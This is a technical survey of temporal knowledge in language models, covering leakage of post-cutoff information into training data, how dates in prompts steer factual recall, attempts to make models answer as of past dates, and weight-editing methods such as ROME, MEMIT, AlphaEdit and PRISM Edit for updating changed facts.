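Even if a model's pretraining text contains nothing from after its cutoff, the model can still learn about later events during fine-tuning, since most example conversations come from present-day people or models. He et al. used GPT-4.1 to screen such examples and kept only those it labeled with full confidence as text someone could have written before 2000. They used the same examples for every cutoff, which may have shifted the language of the models with later cutoffs toward that of the 1990s.

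Kelly and colleagues used a smaller OpenAI model to remove statements that could go out of date. This is different from removing information that dates from after the cutoff, so some later knowledge gets through. For example, they instructed the model to keep sentences such as "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering", because that fact about a programming tool will never change. But React 18 came out in 2022, so a model with a 2013 cutoff should not know about it.

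The stricter solution is to build the examples from old documents. *DatedGPT* used about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year. The pairs could contain only words from that year's source document and a short list of connecting words. TypewriterLM's answers followed a similar rule. Talkie learned first from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then trained on tasks that Claude graded. After this training, an earlier version answered in the style of a modern web list.

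### Crawl dates and publication dates

DatedGPT acknowledges that a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. Later models may therefore train on old text, but no point-in-time model trains on text written after its cutoff. The same is true of the system of Faro and colleagues.

A web page can contain information newer than the date printed on it. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collected 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. They searched Google for pages dated before each question opened and had a language model check 38,879 results for later information. The model found later information in 33.2% of the results. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave away the answer. The share of pages with later information was about 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022 but 27% for those from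 2025, probably because older pages had more time to change.

One page was a missile database, first published in 2017 and since updated with launches up to 2023. Another was an unchanged 2016 article, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A third page said it was last updated in 2020, yet mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. These rates don't apply to the web as a whole, because the searches favored pages about developing events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that search engines also use present knowledge to select old pages. A search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became famous only in 2023.

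Saving a page at a known time keeps later edits out of that copy. But a developer who then removes near-duplicates can lose updated facts. Two copies of a page may differ only in the name of a governor, and keeping just the older copy removes the new name. For this reason, Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each month of their crawls but not between months.

### Which text is worth dating

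Some sources are easy to date. Wikipedia records the time of every edit, and news articles, academic papers and social media posts usually carry a date. One rule can date millions of documents from the same source. Some errors remain, however, such as the 28 files of Federal Reserve minutes that Arunkumar and colleagues found stored under dates 3 to 66 days before their publication.

General web pages are much harder to date, and dating them may not be worth the effort. Many already contain clues to their age, which a model can use to place other text in time, and explicit dates improved the T5 models' scores by only a point or two. However, LLaMA 2 had the same clues available, and its answers still fitted 2019 better than 2022.

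One compromise is to add dates only to reliable sources. Zhao and Zhu's results give this some support, since their small model learned to use dates that appeared on only half its records. But their records covered every person equally well. On the web, a head of government appears in plenty of dated news, while a local official may appear mainly on undated pages and so would benefit least. Software could estimate the missing dates, but the best model Beelen and van Strien trained on old newspapers was off by about six years on average, which is longer than many people hold a job.

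### Wrong dates in front of training text

A model trained with date prefixes is more sensitive to dating errors than a point-in-time model, because a date that is too late also misleads it. How much harm this does depends on whether the errors are random. In the example of the two employers, suppose a share e of the documents carries the wrong year, spread evenly over the other four. The best predictions are then

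P(B | fifth year) = 1 − e,
P(B | any earlier year) = e/4.

If one date in ten is wrong, the model gives B a probability of 90% for the fifth year and 2.5% for each earlier one. The date then provides 0.49 bits of information per document instead of 0.72. If a third of the dates are wrong, it provides only 0.21 bits. In both cases, the employer the model rates most probable is still the right one for every year.

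Errors can do more damage when they all go in one direction. If a quarter of the pages from A's years have been edited to name B but keep their original dates, the model gives B a probability of 25% for years before the person moved. If most of the pages have been edited, it will name B for those years. Crawl dates cause the opposite error by putting the newest year in front of old pages that name A.

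This is a particular problem for questions about the present. A developer could reduce it by using separate labels for the year a page was written, if known, and the year it was collected. The model would then no longer learn to treat the contents of an old page collected in 2026 as true in 2026.

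## How a date in the prompt changes the answer

Even a model trained on mostly undated text may give different answers to "Who coached the team in 2015?" and "Who coached the team in 2019?" To get both right, its weights must store both coaches and link each to a period in some way. Three studies have traced how models use that link when the prompt includes a year. Other researchers have tested how far users can rely on it, including whether a model can answer as if a past date were the present.

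### Temporal heads

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has many attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. It also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately and seems to store much of the model's factual knowledge. In causal tracing, researchers remove or replace an internal value, run the model again and measure how much the answer changes.

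The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so the year must affect that vector to change the answer. A token can draw only on tokens before it, so the year can affect the words "the team" in "In 2019, the team's coach was" but not in "Who coached the team in 2019?", where it comes after them. The three studies mostly put the year first.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that matter only for facts that change. They used prompts such as "In 2009, the president of South Korea was", along with timeless facts such as the color of a fruit's flesh. For each prompt, they estimated which of a model's internal connections the right answer depended on. A few heads, which they called temporal heads, appeared in almost all the results for dated facts and in none of those for timeless facts. They then set the output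 of these heads to zero. The table shows the average probability of the right answer before and after, in percent:

| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 |

Without the heads, the models more often chose a value from the wrong year. The heads also responded, though less strongly, when the prompt referred to the year of the Athens Olympics instead of 2004. In one test, Park and colleagues recorded the output of a Llama 2 head on prompts where the model answered correctly for a given year, and added it to a prompt where the model answered incorrectly. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president in the year the prompt asked about.

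However, Llama 2 kept 86% of its average probability on dated facts after both heads were disabled, and Phi-3-mini kept 73%. Either the year also affects the answer through other parts of the model, or the models were getting many of the answers right without using it.

### Features that respond to years

In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) looked at the MLP layers instead. A single unit in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated things, so they used transcoders. A transcoder uses many more units to imitate an MLP layer, with only a few active at once. These units, called features, are easier to interpret.

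Researchers found 31 features in Gemma 2 2B that were active whatever the year, mostly in layers 4 to 7. For each year from 2020 to 2024, they found about 40 more that responded reliably to that year. Some of these linked the year to its events, including one that responded to text about the coronavirus pandemic.

Reversing the 31 general features lowered the model's score on questions about 2020 from 0.908 to 0.381, while reversing 31 random features lowered it only to 0.736. The reference answers came from the model itself, so the scores measure how much its answers changed more than how often they were true. The score of 0.381 is also below the 0.514 the model scored when the question asked about the most recent case instead of 2020. Some of the lost probability went to answers that fitted neither version of the question, so the model did not simply fall back on the answer it would give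 without a year.

Turning features up worked less well. Amplifying the features for 2020 about fivefold while asking for the most recent case raised the score against the 2020 answers from 0.071 to 0.177, compared with 0.351 when the question included the year. The method was also less precise in Qwen3 4B, where reversing the general features had a large effect on tests of arithmetic and common sense. Reversing them had no such effect in Gemma or a small Llama model.

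### Two routes from the year to the answer

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give the most detailed account in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They studied four models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. They used TempLAMA questions whose answer had changed, keeping only those for which the model gave at least two different answers in the right years.

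The first experiment blocked attention to the year a few layers at a time. Blocking it from the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer, mainly in the early and middle layers. Blocking it from the last token lowered that probability from the middle layers onward. The year therefore affects the answer both through the subject's tokens and directly.

To examine how the year affects the answer through the subject, Niwa and colleagues ran the same prompt with two different years and copied the vector at the subject's last token from one run into the other. This raised the score of the copied year's answer, lowered the score of the other year's answer and barely changed the scores of other answers. A general shift for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. In the coaching example, the vector for "the team" would represent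 the team as it was in 2019. Attention heads then pick out its coach instead of, say, its captain. When the researchers removed the information that the heads most sensitive to the relation took from the subject, the model's top answer changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for comparable random heads.

To test the direct route, the researchers copied only the information that the last token took from the year. This closed between 37% and 49% of the gap between the two years' answers, but almost none of it when they held the MLP layers at the last position fixed. So attention carries the year to the last position, where the MLP layers turn it into a preference for one value.

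Both routes affected the answers to most questions. The route through the subject accounted for 64% to 75% of their combined effect for questions about positions people held, but 20% to 46% for questions about players' teams.

The three accounts largely fit together, since attention has to carry the year and MLP layers have to respond to it. They differ over how much depends on a few specialized parts. Two parallel routes would explain why removing the temporal heads did limited damage. Niwa and colleagues also tested the heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the year. Removing what those heads took from the subject changed the top answer in only 2% to 5% of prompts. This is compatible with the results of Park and colleagues, who removed the whole output of a head, including anything it took directly from the year. Govindan and colleagues found influential year features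 in layer 14 of Gemma, while the method of Park and colleagues, used on the same model, identified heads in layers 0, 2 and 7. These studies all used small models, so the details may differ in current commercial ones.

### Why a year can select a value but not supply one

Niwa and colleagues measured the effect of a year on the margin, which is the right answer's score minus a rival's. A margin of m makes the right answer eᵐ times as probable as the rival. The gains from the two routes roughly add up:

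gain from both ≈ gain through the subject + direct gain.

The sum came within 5% of the combined gain in three models and within 7% in the fourth.

Suppose coach A led the team for nine years and coach B took over in 2019. Without the year in the prompt, A's score is 3 points higher than B's. If "2019" adds 2 points to B's margin by each of the two routes, B finishes 1 point ahead and is about 2.7 times as probable as A. If the training text had only a few reports about B, each route might add just 1 point, and A would still score higher. So naming the year may not help when a model has learned a change too weakly.

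If the training text ended before B's appointment, the model has learned no link between B and the team. A year in the prompt can then only make the model favor one of the coaches it has already learned, which is why the dated T5 models failed on facts that changed after their training period.

### The wording and position of a date

In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tested how the form of a date affects models' answers. They gave six models 3,000 questions that each ended with a year and were based on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4. When the researchers removed the year, the models missed 40% to 49% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. When the researchers replaced it with a phrase such as "5 years ago", the models missed 28% to 50%, although all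 of them could work out which year the phrase meant. Some of these errors would probably occur after any rewording, because models don't answer consistently.

Putting the wrong year in the prompt lowered scores more than leaving the year out. GPT-4 scored 43.1 with the right year and 13.3 with a year that was off by ten. Some of that drop is appropriate because the correct answer can change from year to year, but the drop confirms that the model was using the date.

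Moving the year to the front of the question raised scores by 1% to 5%. This may be because models can pass information about the year through the subject only if the year comes first. But the gain is small, so models must have other ways to use a year at the end. Niwa and colleagues did not test questions with the year at the end.

On 1,000 further questions, GPT-4 scored 27.8 with no date, 32.3 with a relative date, 42.2 with the year, and 43.5 with the year placed first. Including the year raised the score much more than moving it to the front did. These questions are about past years, and telling a model the current year raises separate problems.

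### Answering as of an earlier date

Because training a point-in-time model is expensive, many researchers instead tell an ordinary model to ignore everything after a chosen date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such prompts on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. When asked directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, the models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. For words that had gained new meanings, they succeeded about 70% of the time.

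The success rate was only 19.2% when an event after the cutoff affected the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. Reasoning models did better on these questions, with success rates of about 50% for OpenAI's o3 and 71% for DeepSeek-R1.

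The low figure depends partly on the choice of questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, kept only the questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. With one of the same prompts, GPT-4o then succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% in the original study. On a stricter measure that required the correct earlier answer, it scored 50.5%. Asking it to think step by step lowered this score to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. Having it first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates raised the score to 66.4%.

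Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff up to nine years before the event. Their method raised the success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer under a cutoff was always "No", so a prompt that simply made the model more likely to say no would also have scored well.

Models find it harder to ignore events just after the cutoff. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, asked for the exact dates of about 300 disasters, election results and other events that nobody could have dated in advance. The table shows how often models gave the correct date despite an instruction not to use later information, counting only events they had memorized:

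| Model | Cutoff 1 week before | 1 month before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

The test is somewhat artificial, because the question reveals that the event happened. A low rate can also hide poor answers. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict share prices a year ahead, the instruction reduced the proportion of suspiciously accurate predictions from 86.6% to 7.2%. But the average distance between its predictions and human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491, so the model was often avoiding the real price by giving an unreasonable one.

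### Forecasts that still benefit from later knowledge

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared pretended ignorance with the real thing. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site. Some had been settled before all the models' cutoffs and the rest after. The models had to use only knowledge from before 2023. The researchers scored each forecast by

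(p − y)²,

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and lower is better.

If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on the older and newer questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitics, perhaps because news about elections and wars is so plentiful. Differences in difficulty don't explain the remaining gap, since human forecasters' early predictions scored similarly on the older questions (0.232) and the newer ones (0.243).

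When the models explained their reasoning, more than 98% of the explanations didn't mention later information, yet the gap remained. It was larger for the three reasoning models (0.097) than for the six others (0.067), even though the reasoning models did better on the Olympics type of question. Both results can be true because that test counted changed answers, and a model can change its answer while later knowledge still improves its forecasts.

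Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, detect such influence without knowing what a truly ignorant model would predict. They asked three open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to forecast American interest rates, inflation and growth a year ahead. Each prompt gave the latest figures for all three and told the model to use no other knowledge from the past three years. One version gave the true date, while the other gave the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. A model that relied only on the figures and general economics should make the same forecasts in both cases.

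The researchers collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. For every model and variable, the two sets of forecasts differed by more than chance could explain. The differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the November 2008 figures, all three models forecast lower values when they had the true date, usually because they treated the figures as the start of a recession. DeepSeek's explanations often mentioned no real event and looked reasonable until the researchers compared them with the answers for 2030.

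A model might also react to a date for reasons unrelated to later knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by giving a range of dates up to 2035, with a cutoff in August 2025. Forecasts usually varied much less than in the main test, though in a few cases they varied as much. Eliseev and Seleznev also moved the cutoff in the main test up to the forecast date, and all three models failed again. Some of the difference in that version may come from background knowledge that a forecaster at the time would also have had.

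The coaching example suggests that these instructions fail because a date raises the scores of some answers relative to others but removes nothing from the weights. "November 2008" also strengthens everything the model associates with that month, including how the crisis developed afterward. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that models could recall exact economic figures despite instructions to ignore information from after an earlier date, but showed no recall of figures from after their actual training cutoffs.

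To follow the instruction fully, a model would have to identify which of its associations came from later text. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* suggests that models may fail at this partly because their training text lacks dates. Training with dates might help, but none of these experiments included a model trained that way.

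## Editing facts in the weights

A date in the prompt can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2022, when John Tory was mayor of Toronto. Olivia Chow took over in July 2023. Knowledge editing tries to add that fact by changing a small part of the weights, or by attaching a small extra memory, without retraining the whole model. Some methods can change thousands of facts in a few hours. But most of them treat the old fact as an error, so a model that learns Chow is mayor tends to forget that Tory was mayor before her.

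### A layer that stores keys and values

Most editing methods change the MLP layers, each of which has two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns a token's vector into a vector k, called the key. The second, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the model adds to the token's vector. At the last token of "Toronto", the key would represent the city, and the value would carry facts about it, including its mayor.

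In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found support for this view in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They took 1,000 facts that the model knew and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored the original internal values a few layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

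### ROME: one fact in one layer

On this basis, Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes W in a single middle layer. To get the key kₑ for the fact being edited, ROME runs the model on the subject's name placed after each of 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys. It then searches for a value vₑ that makes the model predict the new answer when vₑ replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Toronto is a", so that the model still treats Toronto as a city.

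The last step is to change W so that it turns kₑ into vₑ and disturbs other facts as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and those of V their values. ROME assumes that pretraining left W as the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ.

The edited matrix Ŵ should fit the same pairs as well as possible while meeting the condition Ŵkₑ = vₑ exactly. Minimizing the error under that condition gives

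Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kₑᵀ,

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ.

Putting this into Ŵkₑ = vₑ gives

Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ kₑ).

The numerator is the difference between the desired value and the value W currently produces. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. Nobody has a full list of a model's keys, so the researchers estimate C from Wikipedia text.

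The update also changes the value of any other key k by Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk. In a simple example, C is the identity matrix, keys have two numbers, and Toronto's key is (1, 0). A city with the key (0, 1) keeps its value, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of Toronto's change, so the model may start naming Chow as its mayor too. In a real model, C⁻¹ reduces this problem by making the update smaller in directions that many keys share.

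Meng and colleagues tested single edits on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. An edit passes if the new, false value becomes more probable than the true one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed 100.0% of the time with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true value was more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well on the edited facts but scored only 40.4% on similar subjects.

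### MEMIT: many facts across several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their editor, MEMIT, doesn't force each new pair to hold exactly. With K₀ and V₀ for the existing keys and values and K₁ and V₁ for the new ones, it minimizes the total error

‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖².

Let Ŵ = W + Δ. Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the equation that W already satisfies gives

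Δ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = R K₁ᵀ, so Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap for all the new facts together. The researchers estimate K₀K₀ᵀ from sample text and multiply it by a constant. A larger constant protects existing facts better but fits the new ones less closely.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it uses layers 3 to 8. It first finds the target vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and that target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the vectors after each layer, because changing one layer affects the next.

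After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in a single batch, MEMIT scored 98.9% with the original wording, 88.6% with other wordings and 73.7% on similar subjects. ROME, which had to make the edits one after another, scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than guessing between the two answers. The MEMIT run took about seven and a half hours.

### AlphaEdit: protecting existing facts

MEMIT accepts some damage to old facts in exchange for a better fit to new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead restrict the update to directions that existing keys don't use. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute a projection matrix P with PK₀ = 0. For any update Δ,

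(W + ΔP) K₀ = WK₀,

so the values of those 100,000 facts stay the same. In the two-number example, protecting the city with the key (0.6, 0.8) leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6) for updates. Toronto's key has a component of 0.8 in that direction, so an update can still change Toronto's value completely while the other city's value stays fixed.

The full update resembles MEMIT's, with Kₚ for the keys of earlier edits, which it also tries to protect:

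ΔP = R K₁ᵀ P (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The protection is only approximate. Real keys leave hardly any direction unused, so AlphaEdit allows updates in directions that the keys use very little. Facts outside the sample have no guarantee of protection. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% with the original wording and 94.2% with other wordings, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. But the model's score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after AlphaEdit's edits.

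### GRACE and WISE: edits in an added memory

Two other editors, GRACE and WISE, leave the original weights unchanged. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both and compares them with its own method. GRACE stores a list of keys and values outside the model and retrieves a value when an input matches its key. WISE adds a second set of weights and a router that selects either the original layer or the added one for each input.

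Both designs should protect unrelated facts well, since most inputs never reach the added memory. Their weak point is deciding which inputs should reach it. The match has to be loose enough to include "Who runs Toronto?" but strict enough to exclude a question about Ottawa.

### When the old value stays true

If a model has a fact wrong, an editor can replace the old value. A change of mayor is harder because the model must now answer Chow for 2024, Tory for 2019, and Chow when the question has no date. MEMIT doesn't allow this because its definition of a valid set of edits excludes two values for the same subject and relation. Its developers also removed such conflicts from their tests.

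The equations show what can go wrong if a developer requests both values anyway. If the key for Toronto is the same in both requests, the least-squares solution lies halfway between the two values,

(v_Tory + v_Chow) / 2,

leaving aside the terms that protect other facts. This vector may not lead the model to either name. It is the averaging problem of undated training text again, with vectors in place of probabilities.

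In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built AToKe, the first benchmark for edits of this kind. It contains 8,820 series of dated facts, such as the clubs a footballer has played for. For each series, they found the latest value that GPT-J could recall, edited in the next one, and asked about both. After a ROME edit, GPT-J answered 99.99% of questions about the new value's dates correctly, but only 2.4% of questions about the old value's dates. MEMIT's scores were almost the same. The edits included dates, but this did not confine them to the periods named.

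Yin and colleagues' remedy, METO, edits the old and new values into the model together, each with its dates, and also trains the model to predict the dates. With METO, ROME's score on past values rose to 20.3% with almost no loss on current ones. MEMIT's rose to 30.3%, but its score on current values fell from 99.7% to 86.4%. When they edited the same fact several times in a row, METO raised the share of surviving past values from under 0.3% to 15.9% with ROME and 21.9% with MEMIT.

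### PRISM Edit: one vector for both values

Huang and colleagues looked for a way to use the model's existing handling of dates. They first traced 500 changing facts through Llama 3 8B, adding noise to the subject or to the date. When the noise was on the subject, the MLP output that helped most when restored was the one at the subject's last token in layer 4. When the noise was on the date, restoring that output hardly helped. The subject's vector was also nearly the same whatever the date. Its cosine similarity across dates was at least 0.97 (1 means the same direction) in layers 4 to 8.

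The date reached the last token of the prompt through attention instead. In an edited model, the researchers blocked attention from that token to the date in layers 2 to 8. The share of facts for which the model got both the current and past answers right fell from 74% to 23%, while accuracy on undated questions stayed at 76%. Blocking the same attention in layers 9 to 15 changed nothing, even though the date signal had appeared strongest there in tracing.

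From this they argue that an edit at the subject's last token cannot produce different values for different dates, because

‖ΔWk_new − ΔWk_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖,

and the two keys are almost identical. The inequality is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of that length. Niwa and colleagues also found that copying the subject's vector from one year's prompt to another's does change the answer. And on GPT-J, AlphaEdit got both answers right for 95.3% of real changing facts when it received the old and new values as separate dated edits. Separating the dates at the subject seems to be difficult in some models but possible in others.

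PRISM Edit avoids the difficulty by searching for one vector that works for every date. It minimizes

L_new + 2 L_old + 2 L_undated + Ω,

where each L is the negative log probability of the right answer to one kind of question, and Ω limits side effects. For Toronto, the right answers would be Chow with a recent date, Tory with an earlier one, and Chow without a date. PRISM Edit then writes the vector into several layers, with a projection like AlphaEdit's, and leaves it to later layers to combine the vector with the date in the question.

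Huang and colleagues tested this on TimeConflict, a new set of 22,708 real changes since January 2023, including Toronto's. They edited 1,000 of these facts into Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, giving each standard editor the old and new values as separate requests. An answer counted only if the model wrote the right name. The scores are percentages:

| Method | Current, dated | Current, reworded | Current, undated | Past, dated | Past, reworded | Both dated answers right |
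|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 13.9 | 2.9 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 9.2 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| METO | 30.5 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 39.7 | 28.3 | 13.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 49.6 | 36.5 | 19.4 |
| WISE | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| GRACE | 95.1 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 96.8 | 13.9 | 93.5 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 48.1 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

GRACE was nearly perfect on the exact prompts it had stored, but did no better than the unedited model on anything else. WISE hardly changed the model, though it might have done better with different settings, since the figures come from the developers of a competing method. PRISM Edit did best on reworded and undated questions, which are closest to what people ask. It took 5.4 seconds per fact, compared with 15.1 for AlphaEdit. But PRISM Edit got both dated answers right for little more than a third of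 the facts.

The test measures whether editing preserves old knowledge less well than it seems to. Before editing, Llama 3 gave the right past value only 15.7% of the time, so for most facts the editing methods had to add both the past and new values. It also already knew some of the new values. When invented values replaced the real new ones, PRISM Edit got both values right for 22.8% of the facts and AlphaEdit for 6.5%. Results also varied widely between models. PRISM Edit's score for both values on the real changes was 97.7% with GPT-J but 41.2% with Qwen3 4B, a more recent model.

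Most of the failures seem to come from writing the vector into the weights. In a check on 100 facts from a dated version of CounterFact, the researchers inserted each vector directly while the model ran, and the model answered all three kinds of question correctly for 98 facts. When they wrote the same vectors into the weights, it got both dated answers right for 74. The hundred simultaneous edits may have interfered with one another.

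PRISM Edit has so far handled only one old and one current value per fact, and the main tests used years, not months or days. Each edit also fixes the answer to an undated question, so the developer has to edit the fact again if it changes, for example after an election.

### Consequences that do not follow

A model edited to name a country's new prime minister may still name the previous one's spouse when asked who the prime minister is married to. It may have learned the link between the country and that spouse separately, from articles that mention both, and the edit doesn't change this link. Yin and colleagues count related facts among the things a good edit should change, and cite earlier benchmarks that test them with multi-step questions.

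An edit can fail to carry over to simple consequences of the new fact, even the same sentence reversed. In ROME and MEMIT, "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" are different associations, so a developer has to edit each one. AToKe tests another simple consequence, whether the edited model can name the previous holder of a position. After a ROME edit, GPT-J answered 1.6% of these questions correctly, and METO raised this to 16.3%.

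An edit can also cause a model to generate made-up consequences of the new fact. After ROME was used to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. These details suit a doctor, but nothing in the edit supported them. After a real update, a model might similarly produce a plausible but made-up account of how the new mayor won.

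### Damage from repeated edits

Facts keep changing, so a developer who relies on editing has to do it repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested GPT-J over a long series of single edits. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model gradually lost earlier edits as well as abilities unrelated to them. The decline was slower with MEMIT, and a single bad edit was less likely to ruin the model, possibly because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers.

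AlphaEdit lasts longer but also has a limit. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original scores for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often the new value was more probable than the old one, in percent:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
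| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models did no better than chance. GPT-J recovered at 10,000, which is strange because another 5,000 edits should not repair a damaged model. Suresh and Hariharan say the recovery may come from the way they ran the evaluation. The damage to Llama 3 8B's general ability is clearer. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

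MEMIT's much better result for 10,000 edits came from one large batch. A developer could copy that approach by keeping the original weights and reapplying the whole list of edits whenever it grows, but the list would have to fit in one batch. The model's design also matters. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 3B (99.8% after 2,000 edits) but failed on Gemma 2 2B (45.3%). Gemma rescales the output of each MLP layer, which probably breaks the assumption that a change in W has a proportional effect.

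### Scoring that flatters editors

Many tests of editing use teacher forcing, in which the tester puts the correct answer into the prompt and checks whether the model predicts each of its tokens. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) points out that the model then predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens instead of the ones it would have produced. A model that would have answered "John Tory" can get credit for predicting "Chow", because the test has already supplied "Olivia". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method scored lower when models wrote their own answers than under teacher forcing, and that the weakest methods lost the most.

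CounterFact's usual measure is also lenient because the new value only has to be more probable than one alternative. After 2,000 ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues recorded a success rate of 64.4%. After the same number of ROME edits to Llama 3, Huang and colleagues found that the model wrote the new value 0.0% of the time. The two studies used different prompts and facts, but a model that can no longer write a sensible sentence can still pass about half of CounterFact by chance. After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Suresh and Hariharan also found probability scores that matched the published ones, even though the models' text was incoherent. They could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code had caused the incoherence.

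### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

A developer can also teach a new fact through ordinary training. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model first writes many texts that treat the fact as true, such as news reports, interviews and encyclopedia entries. The developer then trains the target model on them with the usual next-token objective. The texts can include details that an edit leaves out, such as when Tory resigned, when Chow took office, and who is now married to the mayor. They can also state the fact in both directions and give dates for both the old value and the new one. The developer doesn't need to know which layer stores a fact, so the method should also work on models such as Gemma 2.

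Training on documents takes more computation per fact and can make the model lose facts that the documents don't mention, much as Gemma 2 9B lost other facts when Zhao and Zhu trained it on questions. Replay should limit such losses, and pretraining in date order would reduce the training steps each update takes.

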